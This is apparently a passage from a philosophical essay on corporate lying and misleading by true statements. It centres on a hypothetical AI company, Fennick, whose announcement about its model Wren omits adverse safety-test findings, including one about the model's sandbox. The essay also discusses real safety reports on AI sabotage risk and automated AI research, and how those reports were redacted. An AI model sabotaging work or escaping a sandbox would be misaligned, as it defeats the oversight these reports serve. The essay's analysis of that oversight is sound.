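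Other accounts begin with the audience. Lackey, who writes about testimony (how people learn from what others tell them), distinguishes two senses of testifying. A speaker testifies that q in the first sense if she reasonably intends to convey q, and in the second if her hearer reasonably takes her words to convey q, whatever she intended. Marsili agrees with Lackey that people can testify by implying as well as by asserting. If readers reasonably took Fennick's announcement to convey that the tests found nothing serious, Fennick testified to this in the second sense, even in "separate rounds".

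Requiring an intention protects speakers from audiences who read too much into what they say. But it also lets a company imply less simply by dividing the work of writing more finely. Readers have only the text and can't see who intended what.

An account based on the audience has to explain which inferences are reasonable. That depends largely on how Fennick presents the text. Readers can expect to hear about the problems under the heading "What our safety tests found", but they have less reason to under "Six ways Wren has improved". Fennick could also have cancelled the implication with one sentence, such as "The tests also found some problems, which we describe in the technical report." The absence of such a sentence affects what readers can reasonably infer, whether or not anyone decided to leave it out.

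The simplest description of "separate rounds" is that Fennick conveyed a message it didn't mean. This may show that Fennick owes its readers a correction, but it doesn't show deception. Steffi's remark about "Lewis and the Christians" was innocent, even though it reasonably conveyed to Paul that the talk was about C. S. Lewis, which she didn't mean.

### Lackey's definition of a group lie

Lackey's definition of a group lie, which Hormio quotes, has three clauses. A group G lies to an audience B exactly when:

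1. G tells B that p,
2. G takes p to be false, and
3. in telling B this, G means to be deceptive about whether p is true.

Fennick believes all six published findings, so clause (2) fails if p is one of them. If p is the claim that the tests found nothing serious, clause (1) fails, because Fennick never stated it. An intended implication might satisfy clause (1) under Lackey's broad notion of assertion, but the people who publish the announcement don't aim to convey that claim in any of the five cases.

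Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must satisfy clause (3). In one of Marsili's examples, a security camera has clearly recorded Pete taking part in a robbery. Pete denies it because a local law will give him lower bail if he does, although he knows nobody will believe him. He seems to be lying without trying to deceive anyone. Marsili's definition of a group lie therefore doesn't require an intention to deceive.

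Lackey keeps a link with deception by using "to be deceptive" broadly, to cover trying to hide information as well as trying to create a false belief. At Fennick, legal struck findings 7 and 8 so that plaintiffs wouldn't read them. If that counts as hiding information, then legal intends to be deceptive about the sandbox even in "separate rounds", although it doesn't care what customers believe. One could answer that legal only declined to volunteer the findings, which are still in Fennick's files for a court to demand, and that shredding them would be a clearer case of hiding them.

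The definition can be adapted to true statements, though the adaptation is not Lackey's. A group G intentionally misleads B about q by means of a true statement if and only if:

1. G tells B that p, and p is true,
2. G takes q to be false,
3. in telling B that p, G means to be deceptive about whether q is true, and
4. B comes to believe q, which is false, partly because G told B that p.

The fourth clause is needed because misleading B requires that B end up with a false belief, whereas someone can lie to B without being believed. Nicotella meets all four conditions once at least one customer concludes that the device is safe.

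Fennick meets conditions (1) and (4) in all five cases. "Designed" is the most puzzling, because the researchers know that the tests found serious problems, while only the executive wants readers to be over-reassured. If the researchers' knowledge and the executive's aim both belong to Fennick, the company meets all four conditions even though no one there meets both (2) and (3). Carson requires only that deceivers not believe what they get others to believe. This weaker requirement would make the case less strange, because the executive meets it on her own.

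Marsili can drop the intention from the definition of lying because stating something you believe to be false is already a recognisable offence. Dropping it from the definition of misleading would make that definition too broad, since a company would then intentionally mislead people whenever someone drew a foolish conclusion from one of its true statements and the company knew the conclusion was false. Anyone who drops clause (3) therefore has to replace it, for example with a requirement that the inference be reasonable, or with Krstić's requirement that the statement have the function of misleading.

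### Officially adopting a falsehood

Whether a company is insincere also depends on what it believes, and on some theories a company can choose its beliefs. On joint-acceptance theories, such as Margaret Gilbert's, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's view, even if they privately think otherwise.

Lackey objects that this would let companies escape the charge of lying. Hormio imagines a fossil fuel company whose scientists confirm in an internal report that climate science is sound. The directors believe them, but to protect short-term profits they adopt the official position that the science is uncertain, and the company advertises that position. Hormio calls the advertisement an obvious lie. But if the directors' decision made the position the company's belief, clause (2) of Lackey's definition is not met and the company was sincere, so any company could avoid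 lying by passing a resolution first.

A defender of joint acceptance might require more than a resolution. Ludwig holds that a group's assertion is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in conformity with it. If the fossil fuel company raises its offshore platforms because it expects the sea to rise, its members are not committed to acting as if climate science were unreliable, so the advertisement is insincere. This reply helps less when a falsehood has few practical consequences inside the company. For example, a firm that denies its product causes illness in old age may never face a decision that would reveal what it believes.

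The defender could instead accept the result and say that the company is making a mistake. This is plausible if the company has internalized the position, plans around it, and would defend it in private. It is much less plausible if the directors would drop the position as soon as it stopped being profitable, because then they don't hold it on the basis of evidence.

Lackey distinguishes what a group believes from what it officially accepts. She holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their grounds for believing it fit together coherently. Operative members are those whose role gives them authority over the question. Hormio's account is similar, but she adds that the matter must fall within the group's concerns. Everyone at a stationery firm may admire the same screenwriter, but that doesn't give the firm a view about screenwriting.

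This view of group belief is harder to combine with List and Pettit's. Hormio describes a hiring committee whose imposed voting rules lead it to choose a candidate no member considers the best. She says the committee has decided to hire him but doesn't believe he is the best candidate. Similarly, Fennick's three teams accepted three premises at their meeting and so committed the company to the view that it would gain from a false belief. No team held that view, so by Hormio's standard it was Fennick's official position and not its belief.

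### Hormio's narrative constraint

A harder case for Lackey's definition is a company whose leaders believe the false thing they say. In a second version of Hormio's example, the directors of the fossil fuel company reject their scientists' report because they think climate change is a socialist ploy. They publish the same advertisement and believe all of it.

Hormio responds with what she calls the narrative constraint, which applies to highly organised groups that claim expertise on a subject. Their honest statements have to meet two conditions:

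- **Narrative coherence:** the statement doesn't conflict with the group's earlier statements, with what it knows, or with the beliefs of the relevant subgroups, unless the group gives a coherent rationale.
- **Narrative intention:** the group formed its position in good faith, on the best available evidence.

A coherent rationale for a change of position might be new evidence or an admission that the group used to be wrong. Good faith doesn't require being right. A group that recommends a medical treatment after reasonable research is honest even if someone has just developed a better, little-known one. A group that orders a consultant's report with slanted questions is not acting in good faith.

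A group's knowledge includes its operating knowledge, which is what the people who need it for their roles either know or can look up. Hormio's example is a choir of 50 people. Only the three members who book concerts know the provisional autumn dates, but they have told the choir's leaders that there is a schedule. The choir therefore knows the dates, although most of its singers don't. Operating knowledge can even be in files that no current member has read, provided the people who need the files can access them.

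This explains why Brown's university department doesn't know about the harassment, since neither of the two people who know about it learned of it through a role that deals with complaints. Findings 7 to 10 are part of Fennick's operating knowledge because the researchers' job was to discover and report them, even though the person who does the last check has never seen them.

The fossil fuel company fails the coherence condition in the same way. Its scientists are the operative members on whether climate science is reliable, while the directors are operative members only on how the company should respond to it. Hormio concludes that the company lies in the advertisement even though the directors believe what it says. She adds that a position based on wishful thinking is more like a desire than a belief, because beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence.

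Hormio's real example is the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2019 its new administrator said that climate change was not one of the top environmental crises. The agency's scientists had reported otherwise for years, and no new evidence had suggested that the threat was smaller. The administrator had the authority to speak for the agency. Hormio concludes that the agency lied, whatever he personally believed and even if no other member intended to deceive. She places the intentional deception at the level of the group, in the conflict between the agency's statement and what it had previously said and knew.

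The example may not support this strong conclusion, because ranking one crisis above another is partly a judgement about priorities. An administrator could accept everything in the scientists' reports and still think unsafe drinking water deserved more attention. Hormio allows for something like this when she says that the fossil fuel company would be in a different position if it accepted the science but argued against immediate action on economic grounds.

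Incoherence is also not always intentional. A person who contradicts something she knows may have forgotten it or failed to make the connection. Large organisations contradict themselves all the time, and some of those contradictions must be accidents.

Hormio separates lies from honest mistakes by how far the statement departs from what the group knew and how often the group repeats it. A false claim made a few times might be a mistake, but she counts a repeated false message as a lie. Repetition seems better treated as evidence of a lie than as what makes a claim a lie. A company might leave the wrong telephone number on its website for ten years because nobody checked. If customers kept complaining and the number stayed up, it would be harder to believe that this was an accident.

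She also describes narratively confused groups, such as a new cooperative or political party that may make false statements because its members work toward different ends and it hasn't yet formed clear aims. Fennick's teams also work toward different ends, but this excuse is weaker for an established company with written review rules.

Each of Fennick's six sentences satisfies the coherence condition, since each agrees with what the researchers know. To count the announcement as insincere, we would have to apply the condition to its overall impression as well, which goes beyond what Hormio proposes. Fennick would then fail the condition in all five cases, because what readers conclude conflicts with findings 7 to 10. The good-faith condition is less useful here, because Fennick's researchers formed their view of Wren carefully and on good evidence. The warnings disappeared only later, on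 the way to publication.

Failing the constraint wouldn't make the announcement a lie, because Hormio offers her two conditions as requirements for honesty, not as a full account of lying, and Fennick still hasn't stated anything false. Hormio's way of telling lies from mistakes is also useful for misleading statements. The gap between the draft and the published text is wide, but in "separate rounds" Fennick has published only one such announcement, which is compatible with a mistake. "Kept because it works" involves a long series of such announcements. In "left uncorrected", Fennick could have retracted the message, as Hormio says a group can do after a bad spokesperson has misrepresented it.

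### Google DeepMind on AI that builds AI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made two statements in the autumn of 2026 that show how hard the coherence condition can be to apply. The first is in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model. One finding in its chapter on loss of control is that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next is that some parts of this research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

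The second statement comes from an interview with the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, which the Financial Times published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article adds that it contributed to a faster launch schedule. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives his description as "a significant factor". These are journalists' paraphrases, so little should be inferred from the choice between "major" and "significant".

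The two statements are consistent if AI speeds up parts of the work without greatly speeding up the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 20 of which go on writing code, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The coding now takes 4 days and the project takes 84. An engineer could honestly call AI a major factor in how the team works, and a safety analyst could honestly say the project as a whole hasn't sped up very much. The safety report's figures, as given in The News International, are consistent with this explanation. AI creates over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but around 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own.

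AI could even be a major cause of progress when progress isn't accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

Things may also have changed between the two statements. New evidence is one of Hormio's examples of a coherent rationale, and the laboratory released several more models after the October report. But it released all four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so it must have done much of the work on them before the report or at about the same time. This explanation would be more convincing if Google had said that its assessment had changed.

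On a less favourable reading, the statements conflict. If help from AI is a major reason why the laboratory's models are getting better and coming out sooner, its research as a whole should have sped up, but the October report found no significant acceleration. The launch schedule is weak evidence of faster research on its own, though, because a company can release models more often without speeding up the work behind them.

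If the statements do conflict, Hormio's constraint would count against the later one, because Kavukcuoglu, like the head of the environmental agency, would be contradicting his organisation's own assessment without giving a rationale. But the October report could be the wrong one. A company has some reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about its place in the AI race. The constraint can show that two statements conflict, but we need other evidence to tell which is insincere, if either is.

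The consistent reading seems more likely, since the October report acknowledges that AI is automating parts of the research. Even so, someone who read only the finding about acceleration would get a very different impression from someone who read only the interview. An estimate of how long the Gemini 4 models would have taken without help from AI would do a lot to settle the matter. If AI saved only a few weeks, both statements could stand, but if it halved the time, Google would need to correct the October finding.

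## What studies of organisations show about misleading statements

The "separate rounds" example stipulates that nobody at Fennick deceives anyone. But when a real company misleads people, someone there may well have intended it, and outsiders can rarely see enough of the drafting to tell.

### Eighty cases of misconduct

Meyer and Choo (2023), in *Harming by Deceit*, looked for deception in a database of penalties that US federal agencies have imposed since 2000. The database sorts about 490,000 cases into eight types of offence, and they studied the ten cases with the largest penalties in each type. These eighty cases account for $236 billion in penalties, 35% of the database's total. Two research assistants classified each case from settlements, consent orders and press releases, and Meyer and Choo reviewed every classification.

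A case counted as harmful deception only if people suffered material harm because of decisions they made while deceived. The bank Merrill Lynch met this test because it told investors that the loans behind its securities were sound, and investors who bought the securities lost money. American Electric Power did not meet it, because the company tried to hide excess emissions that had already happened. Of the 80 cases, 48 involved harmful deception.

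Concealment appeared in 36 of the 48 cases, falsification in 19 and obfuscation in 12, with some cases showing more than one. In 39 of the 48, the victims depended on information that the company controlled. Fennick's readers are in much the same position, although an outside tester knows about the sandbox.

In 45 of the 48 cases, several people took part over an extended period, and agencies had penalised the company more than once for the same kind of misconduct. Meyer and Choo take this as evidence that the deception came from the company's culture or governance. The study can't show that these companies deceived people without any individual being to blame.

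One reason is its definition of deception, which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false, so a case like "separate rounds" could not have been among the 48. The documents also come from agencies that were building a case. The authors acknowledge that agencies are more likely to pursue misconduct that has a motive, and may attribute knowledge to a company that didn't have it. For these reasons, and because the sample contains only the largest penalties, the 60% is not an estimate of how common deception is.

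The study also had no data on how the companies were governed. "Several people over several years" could describe a conspiracy or a practice "kept because it works". In the passage the authors quote about Merrill Lynch, the Justice Department states that the bank "knew" many of the loans were defective, because it had checked samples. The passage doesn't show whether the people who reassured investors had seen those checks. Meyer and Choo treat talk of deceptive organisations as shorthand for what the organisations' members do, and take no position on how to divide the blame.

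In some firms, everyone involved knows that they are misleading people. Jenkins and Delbridge studied VoiceTel, a company whose receptionists answered the telephone for other businesses and hid from callers that they worked for a subcontractor. The business had depended on this deception from the start, and it was a normal part of the receptionists' job. An outsider who knew only that many employees had misled callers for years couldn't tell whether any of them meant to.

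### Teams that deceive on purpose

Experimenters can record what people say while they decide, which prosecutors can rarely do. Sutter used this method in *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007; published in The Economic Journal in 2009) to study people who deceive with true statements.

In his game, a sender knows what two options pay. Option A is better for the receiver and option B is better for the sender. The sender tells the receiver that one of them "will earn you more money", and the receiver chooses between them knowing nothing else. In one version, A pays the sender €5 and the receiver €15, while B pays the sender €15 and the receiver €5. A sender who expects the receiver to disbelieve the message can try to get option B by truthfully recommending A.

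Sutter ran three versions with different payoffs, first with 285 pairs of individuals and then with 68 pairs of teams of two or three people. The ranges below cover all three versions.

| What senders did | Individuals | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent the false message | 35–59% | 23–25% |
| Sent the true message but expected the receiver to choose B | 25–32% | 45–67% |
| Expected the receiver to choose B, whatever they sent | 61–89% | 68–88% |

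Thirty-seven teams sent the true message while expecting the receiver to choose B. Sutter had videotaped their discussions, and in 34 of them someone explicitly argued that the truth would earn the team more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. The other three teams just wanted to avoid lying. Counting only false messages would therefore make teams look more honest.

These were attempts to deceive, and many of them must have failed, because receiving teams followed the message 59% of the time. Sutter's receivers go wrong if they distrust a true message, unlike Fennick's readers, who go wrong because they trust one. In both cases, though, a true text doesn't show what its writers wanted, but a recording of their discussion can.

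Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, compared how often people lie alone and in groups. Each of 273 participants watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. Reporting a 5 paid the most, whatever the die had shown, and the experimenters could identify every lie. Participants first reported alone. Some then reported alone again, while others watched the same video in groups of three and chatted online for up to five minutes before each privately entered a number.

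In this second round, 61.5% of participants on their own lied, compared with 89.7% in groups that earned money only if all three members reported the same number and 86.3% in groups whose members were paid separately. So a wish to help the rest of the group doesn't seem to explain why groups lied more than individuals. Even groups whose members had all reported honestly in the first round mostly lied in the second, though some of those members had seen a 5 in the first round and had no reason to lie then.

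The chats may explain part of it. Independent coders found an argument for dishonesty in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19. After the chats, participants also expected many more people in an earlier experiment to have reported a 5. But all three members lied in 65 groups, so in at least 25 of those the coders found no argument for dishonesty. Perhaps someone typed "5?" and the others agreed. An investigator who searched a company's messages for arguments for misleading the public could miss a similar exchange.

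A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Honesty of Groups*, Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024) had 1,677 people in 477 groups discuss by video chat what to report. Larger groups lied more, and the members' own honesty didn't fully explain their groups' behaviour. According to IZA's *Larger all male groups most prone to lying*, groups of four lied at twice the rate of groups of two, which the researchers attribute to people sharing the guilt. These findings call for some caution, because Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, questions the quality of work in this field generally.

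These results give reason to worry about the three heads in "foreseen", who meet, compare the texts and decide together. We can learn much less from them about "separate rounds". Everyone in Kocher's groups had seen the die and knew that the number they entered was false. Fennick's reviewers never discuss the announcement, and each of them approves only true sentences. To study a case like theirs, an experimenter would have to give reviewers separate copies of a text, merge their cuts, and ask them what they expect readers to believe.

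### How warnings faded before the Challenger launch

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of a warning getting lost in an organisation although nobody hid it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known since 1981 that the gas sometimes damaged the rubber O-rings meant to seal these joints.

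According to Vaughan, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, analysed the damage each time and concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety. Once a shuttle had returned safely with a damaged ring, similar damage on the next flight looked normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, because the engineers kept revising what counted as an acceptable risk.

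The warnings also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. Before each flight, Thiokol's engineers briefed NASA's project managers, who briefed their own superiors, and so on. Higher levels had more systems to cover and less time for each, so a problem that engineers had already analysed and accepted got a line or two, or nothing. The summaries that senior officials heard were accurate but left out the engineers' uncertainty. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can keep people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them.

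The NASA case resembles Fennick's review, where warnings disappear for ordinary reasons and the final readers see only what remains. But NASA's briefings were internal, and senior officials could have asked for more detail, whereas Fennick's readers can't question the research team.

The night before the launch is harder to describe as a gradual loss of information. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching because of the cold. NASA managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and the company withdrew its objection. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Vaughan thinks the NASA managers were following their reporting rules, since on paper Thiokol no longer objected. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised a tendency at the managers' centre to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

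Other critics think Vaughan makes the disaster look too innocent. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she emphasises culture too much and power too little, because managers who wanted to launch overruled engineers who didn't. In his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol engineer who refused to sign the launch recommendation, accused officials of covering up what had happened.

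Both sides may be right about different periods. The years of shrinking briefings are good evidence that warnings can fade without anyone hiding them. But on the last night, several people fully understood the warning, and the question is why they didn't pass it on.

### How AI laboratories review their safety reports

AI companies disclose more about their reviews than they used to, and in some respects their procedures are better than Fennick's. In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic said it had removed passages that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. An internal team and some outside reviewers could read the full version, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were appropriate.

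METR (2026), one of those reviewers, received five passages that are missing from the public version. It judged the cuts partly on their scope and on whether it agreed with the stated reasons. So someone had the job of comparing the two texts, which nobody has at Fennick. In a 2025 pilot of this arrangement, Anthropic published its reviewers' criticisms alongside its own report, including some it didn't endorse.

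Companies can also control what outside reviewers publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5 did lead to cuts. METR's Lucas Sato said these were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

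Anthropic made much heavier cuts a few weeks after the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts, and did. Readers who know that evidence is missing have less reason to assume they have seen everything important, but Fennick's readers get no such notice.

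METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of them could withdraw without METR telling anyone. They could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Several interesting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither fully defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

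This is the closest documented parallel to Fennick's procedure, since people removed one detail after another and judged each to be minor. METR stands by its conclusions and may well be right that the details didn't matter. But judging each cut to be minor doesn't show that they were minor together. METR's staff at least knew about the problem and described it to readers, which makes it hard to accuse them of deception.

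Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a more troubling example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

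If these quotations are accurate, the public sentence matches the company's best estimate but leaves out how close and how uncertain it was. The omission could be an attempt to reassure people, or an editor might have thought the best estimate was enough. Anthropic showed METR the private version, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the difference. The underlying disagreement was also limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

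According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the same report and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail. The company therefore knew of the problem when it published the report, which looks more like "foreseen" than "separate rounds", although it published the criticism too.

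There is no documented case of an AI company misleading the public without anyone there deceiving anyone. These disclosures don't prove that anyone did deceive the public, either. They describe who could remove what, and sometimes why, but not what the people involved expected readers to believe. Accounts from former staff, such as Kokotajlo's remark about a "chilling effect" at OpenAI, don't settle whether anyone deceived the public.

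### Whether someone always notices

A sceptic might therefore doubt that "separate rounds" ever happens. Fennick's coordinator has both edited copies in front of her, and the sceptic will say that anyone who receives ten findings and passes on only the six good ones must know what she has done.

The sceptic's case is strong if many people could notice the problem. If twenty people work on an announcement and each independently has a 10% chance of realising that it will mislead readers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But most of Fennick's reviewers never see both the draft and the final text. If only the coordinator and one other person see enough to notice, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

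Over ten announcements, however, those two people have twenty chances between them to notice, and the probability that at least one of them does is back to 88%. A single misleading announcement is therefore much more likely to go unnoticed than a long series of them. This makes "kept because it works" less realistic than "separate rounds", unless staff change often or nobody reads old announcements.

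The problem is also fairly hard for the coordinator to notice. She can see that four findings are missing, but editors often cut things, and she may assume that the technical report covers them. To realise that the statement will mislead readers, she has to imagine what a stranger would conclude from six sentences, when she has just read all ten. Thiokol's engineers and the participants in Kocher's experiment didn't have to do this, because the engineers already knew about the danger and the participants could see the number on the die.

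Even if someone always notices the problem, as the sceptic claims, that person may not deceive anyone. A researcher who spots it and emails the head of communications, who is on holiday, hasn't deceived anyone. If the coordinator realises what readers will think and sends the text on anyway, she is in the same position as the three heads in "foreseen", who don't aim to mislead anyone.

To show that nobody noticed, investigators would need every draft and message, and separate interviews with the staff. They could ask each reviewer to predict what readers would believe, before revealing what readers did believe. If all the reviewers expected readers to know about the sandbox, that would be good evidence of innocence. But few companies have a reason to investigate themselves this way, and enforcement agencies seldom publish long documents about cases in which they found no culprit, so cases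 like "separate rounds" could be common and still leave very little evidence.

### Wilful blindness

Some people suspect something and take care not to find out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court gave a standard definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A person is wilfully blind to a fact if she believes there is a high probability that it is true and deliberately acts to avoid learning that it is. This is more than carelessness, which requires no suspicion, and more than recklessness, since a reckless person may know of a risk without doing anything to avoid learning more.

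In that case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents. He didn't find the rival's patent and reported no infringement. His letter was sincere, but the company had deliberately not told him about the copying, which would have shown him where to look.

Fennick's coordinator isn't wilfully blind in "separate rounds", because she suspects nothing. She would meet both conditions if she felt uneasy about how cheerful the merged text had become and switched off the display of deleted sentences to avoid thinking about it. The executive in "designed" probably meets them too if she stays away from individual announcements so that she can deny knowing what her rules removed.

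Wilful blindness can substitute for knowing that a statement is misleading, but not for intending to mislead. The coordinator who hides the deletions is about as culpable as if she had read them and known that the text was misleading, but she still may not want readers to believe anything false. So wilful blindness at most turns the "separate rounds" case into a version of the "foreseen" case.

### When a company deceives itself

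A company can also mislead its own staff. Zsámboki (2024), in *Organisational self-deception*, adopts the philosopher Eric Funkhouser's minimal account of self-deception. On this account, people deceive themselves when a motive such as a desire or a fear leads them to handle evidence irrationally, whether or not they intend to deceive themselves. In one of Zsámboki's examples, a communications department reports only good results in its press releases. The company then bases its annual performance report on those releases and overrates itself as a result.

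Fennick could easily do the same. Suppose its annual report to the board draws on the year's announcements because they are short and lawyers have already approved them. The directors read of six favourable findings and no adverse ones. A year later, the chief executive tells an interviewer that Fennick's tests have never found a serious problem. His own researchers know this is false, but he believes it because the announcements, though true, left out the adverse findings.

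Self-deception is puzzling in a single person because she seems to have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and to trick herself without seeing through the trick. Neither puzzle arises in a company, where the researchers can know about the sandbox while the directors sincerely believe there was no incident. But this also makes it doubtful that the company has deceived *itself*, since one could just as well say that one department misled another.

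The description fits better if a motive explains why nobody checks. If the directors ask for the full test results whenever an announcement contains bad news, but never when it contains only good news, their wish for good news is affecting how they handle evidence. If they never ask for test results, they are just badly informed.

Fennick's decisions about Wren's access would show whether it relies on the announcement or the findings. If it gives Wren free access to its internal systems because the announcement mentioned no problems, the company has been misled by its own announcement. If it keeps Wren in a tightly restricted sandbox while the public reads that all is well, the people who run its internal systems are still acting on findings 7 to 10.

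## How courts treat a false statement when knowledge and speech lie with different people

Suppose an investor relies on the interview in which Fennick's chief executive sincerely but wrongly said that the company's tests had never found a serious problem. She loses money and sues Fennick for fraud. She can show that the statement was false and that other people at Fennick knew the truth, but the chief executive who made the statement did not. Courts have been deciding cases like hers since at least 1840.

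### Two innocent minds in English law

In Cornfoot v Fowke (1840), Cornfoot employed an agent to find a tenant for his furnished house. Fowke asked the agent whether there was any objection to the house, and the agent said there was none. The house next door was a brothel, which Cornfoot knew and the agent didn't. When Fowke found out, he refused to take the house. Cornfoot sued him for breaking the agreement, and Fowke pleaded fraud. Most of the judges rejected this defence because the agent believed what he said and Cornfoot hadn't told him to say it. Lord Abinger dissented.

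More than a century later, the English Court of Appeal heard a case with similar facts, *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). Strain was selling a bungalow through another firm of estate agents. Skinner, a partner in that firm, told the buyers that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They paid £2,400 in 1949, and soon afterwards cracks appeared and the building began to settle, as it had four times before. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he hadn't authorised it and didn't know Skinner was making it.

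The buyers argued that an owner and his agent are one person in law, so it didn't matter which of them knew the truth and which made the statement. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, disagreed. He accepted that you can add one person's knowledge to another's, but held that two innocent states of mind don't add up to a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

In his trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin distinguished two senses of knowing a fact. In the first, a man knows it once he has been told it and has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain", where he can find it if he needs it. In the second, he knows it only when he is fully conscious of it. Devlin held that deceit requires conscious knowledge, because it is dishonest to make a statement while conscious that it is false. Strain could presumably have described the bungalow's history if asked, but he couldn't have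 been conscious that Skinner's statement was false if he didn't know Skinner had made it.

Fennick's knowledge of findings 7 to 10 is mostly stored. The researchers can produce the findings on request, but in "separate rounds" nobody has them in mind while thinking about what readers will conclude. Hormio's operating knowledge is even further from what Devlin required, because it can include files that no current employee has read.

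Before he became a judge, Devlin had written an article about dividing the "ingredients" of fraud between two people. He called the division fraudulent if an owner deliberately keeps his agent ignorant, hoping that the agent will say something the owner knows to be false. The owner is then liable. The division is innocent if the owner doesn't think to mention the truth. The buyers of the bungalow also alleged a fraudulent division, and Devlin came fairly close to agreeing. He didn't believe some of Strain's evidence and acquitted him of fraud only "with reservations".

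"Separate rounds" is an innocent division, so Fennick would not be liable for deceit. "Designed" looks more like a fraudulent one, because the executive arranged for people who would not see the bad news to publish reassuring statements. She doesn't know that the Wren announcement will mislead anyone, but English law also treats a statement as fraudulent if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A court might apply the same reasoning to someone who arranges for others to speak.

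The three heads in "foreseen" have the conscious knowledge that Devlin required. All six sentences are true, but English courts can treat a half-truth as a false statement. A respectable motive is no defence to deceit. The heads' best argument would be that they vouched only for six true sentences, but they would probably struggle to persuade a judge, since they knew what readers would take those sentences to mean.

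The buyers of the bungalow could also point to a 1907 case, in which the Lord Chancellor had said that it doesn't matter whether the owner or the agent made the statement, or which of them had the "guilty knowledge". In *Armstrong*, Lord Justice Singleton replied that knowledge is guilty only if someone is dishonest. He and his colleagues thought the 1907 case was about a fraudster whose false information reaches the victim through an innocent person.

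Singleton added that claims against companies may be harder to decide. If an officer writes something untrue when many of his colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that he didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. The court would be using what the colleagues knew as evidence of what the officer himself thought, not combining their states of mind with his. The investor could therefore ask why Fennick's chief executive, who could have called his head of research at any time, spoke so confidently about tests he had never looked into.

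### Adding up what employees know

In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an American federal appeals court was more willing to combine what different people knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged it with a crime.

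The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees, and that a company shouldn't escape liability because no single employee knew the whole requirement.

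Knowledge can be combined in this way because facts have logical consequences. Suppose a teller knows that a customer has just withdrawn $12,000, and a manager knows that the bank must report any withdrawal over $10,000. Together, these facts imply that the bank must file a report, even if neither employee has realised it.

Intentions don't combine like this. Combining the aims of legal and communications gives Fennick the aim of publishing a readable page that won't lead to lawsuits, but not the aim of making readers believe something false.

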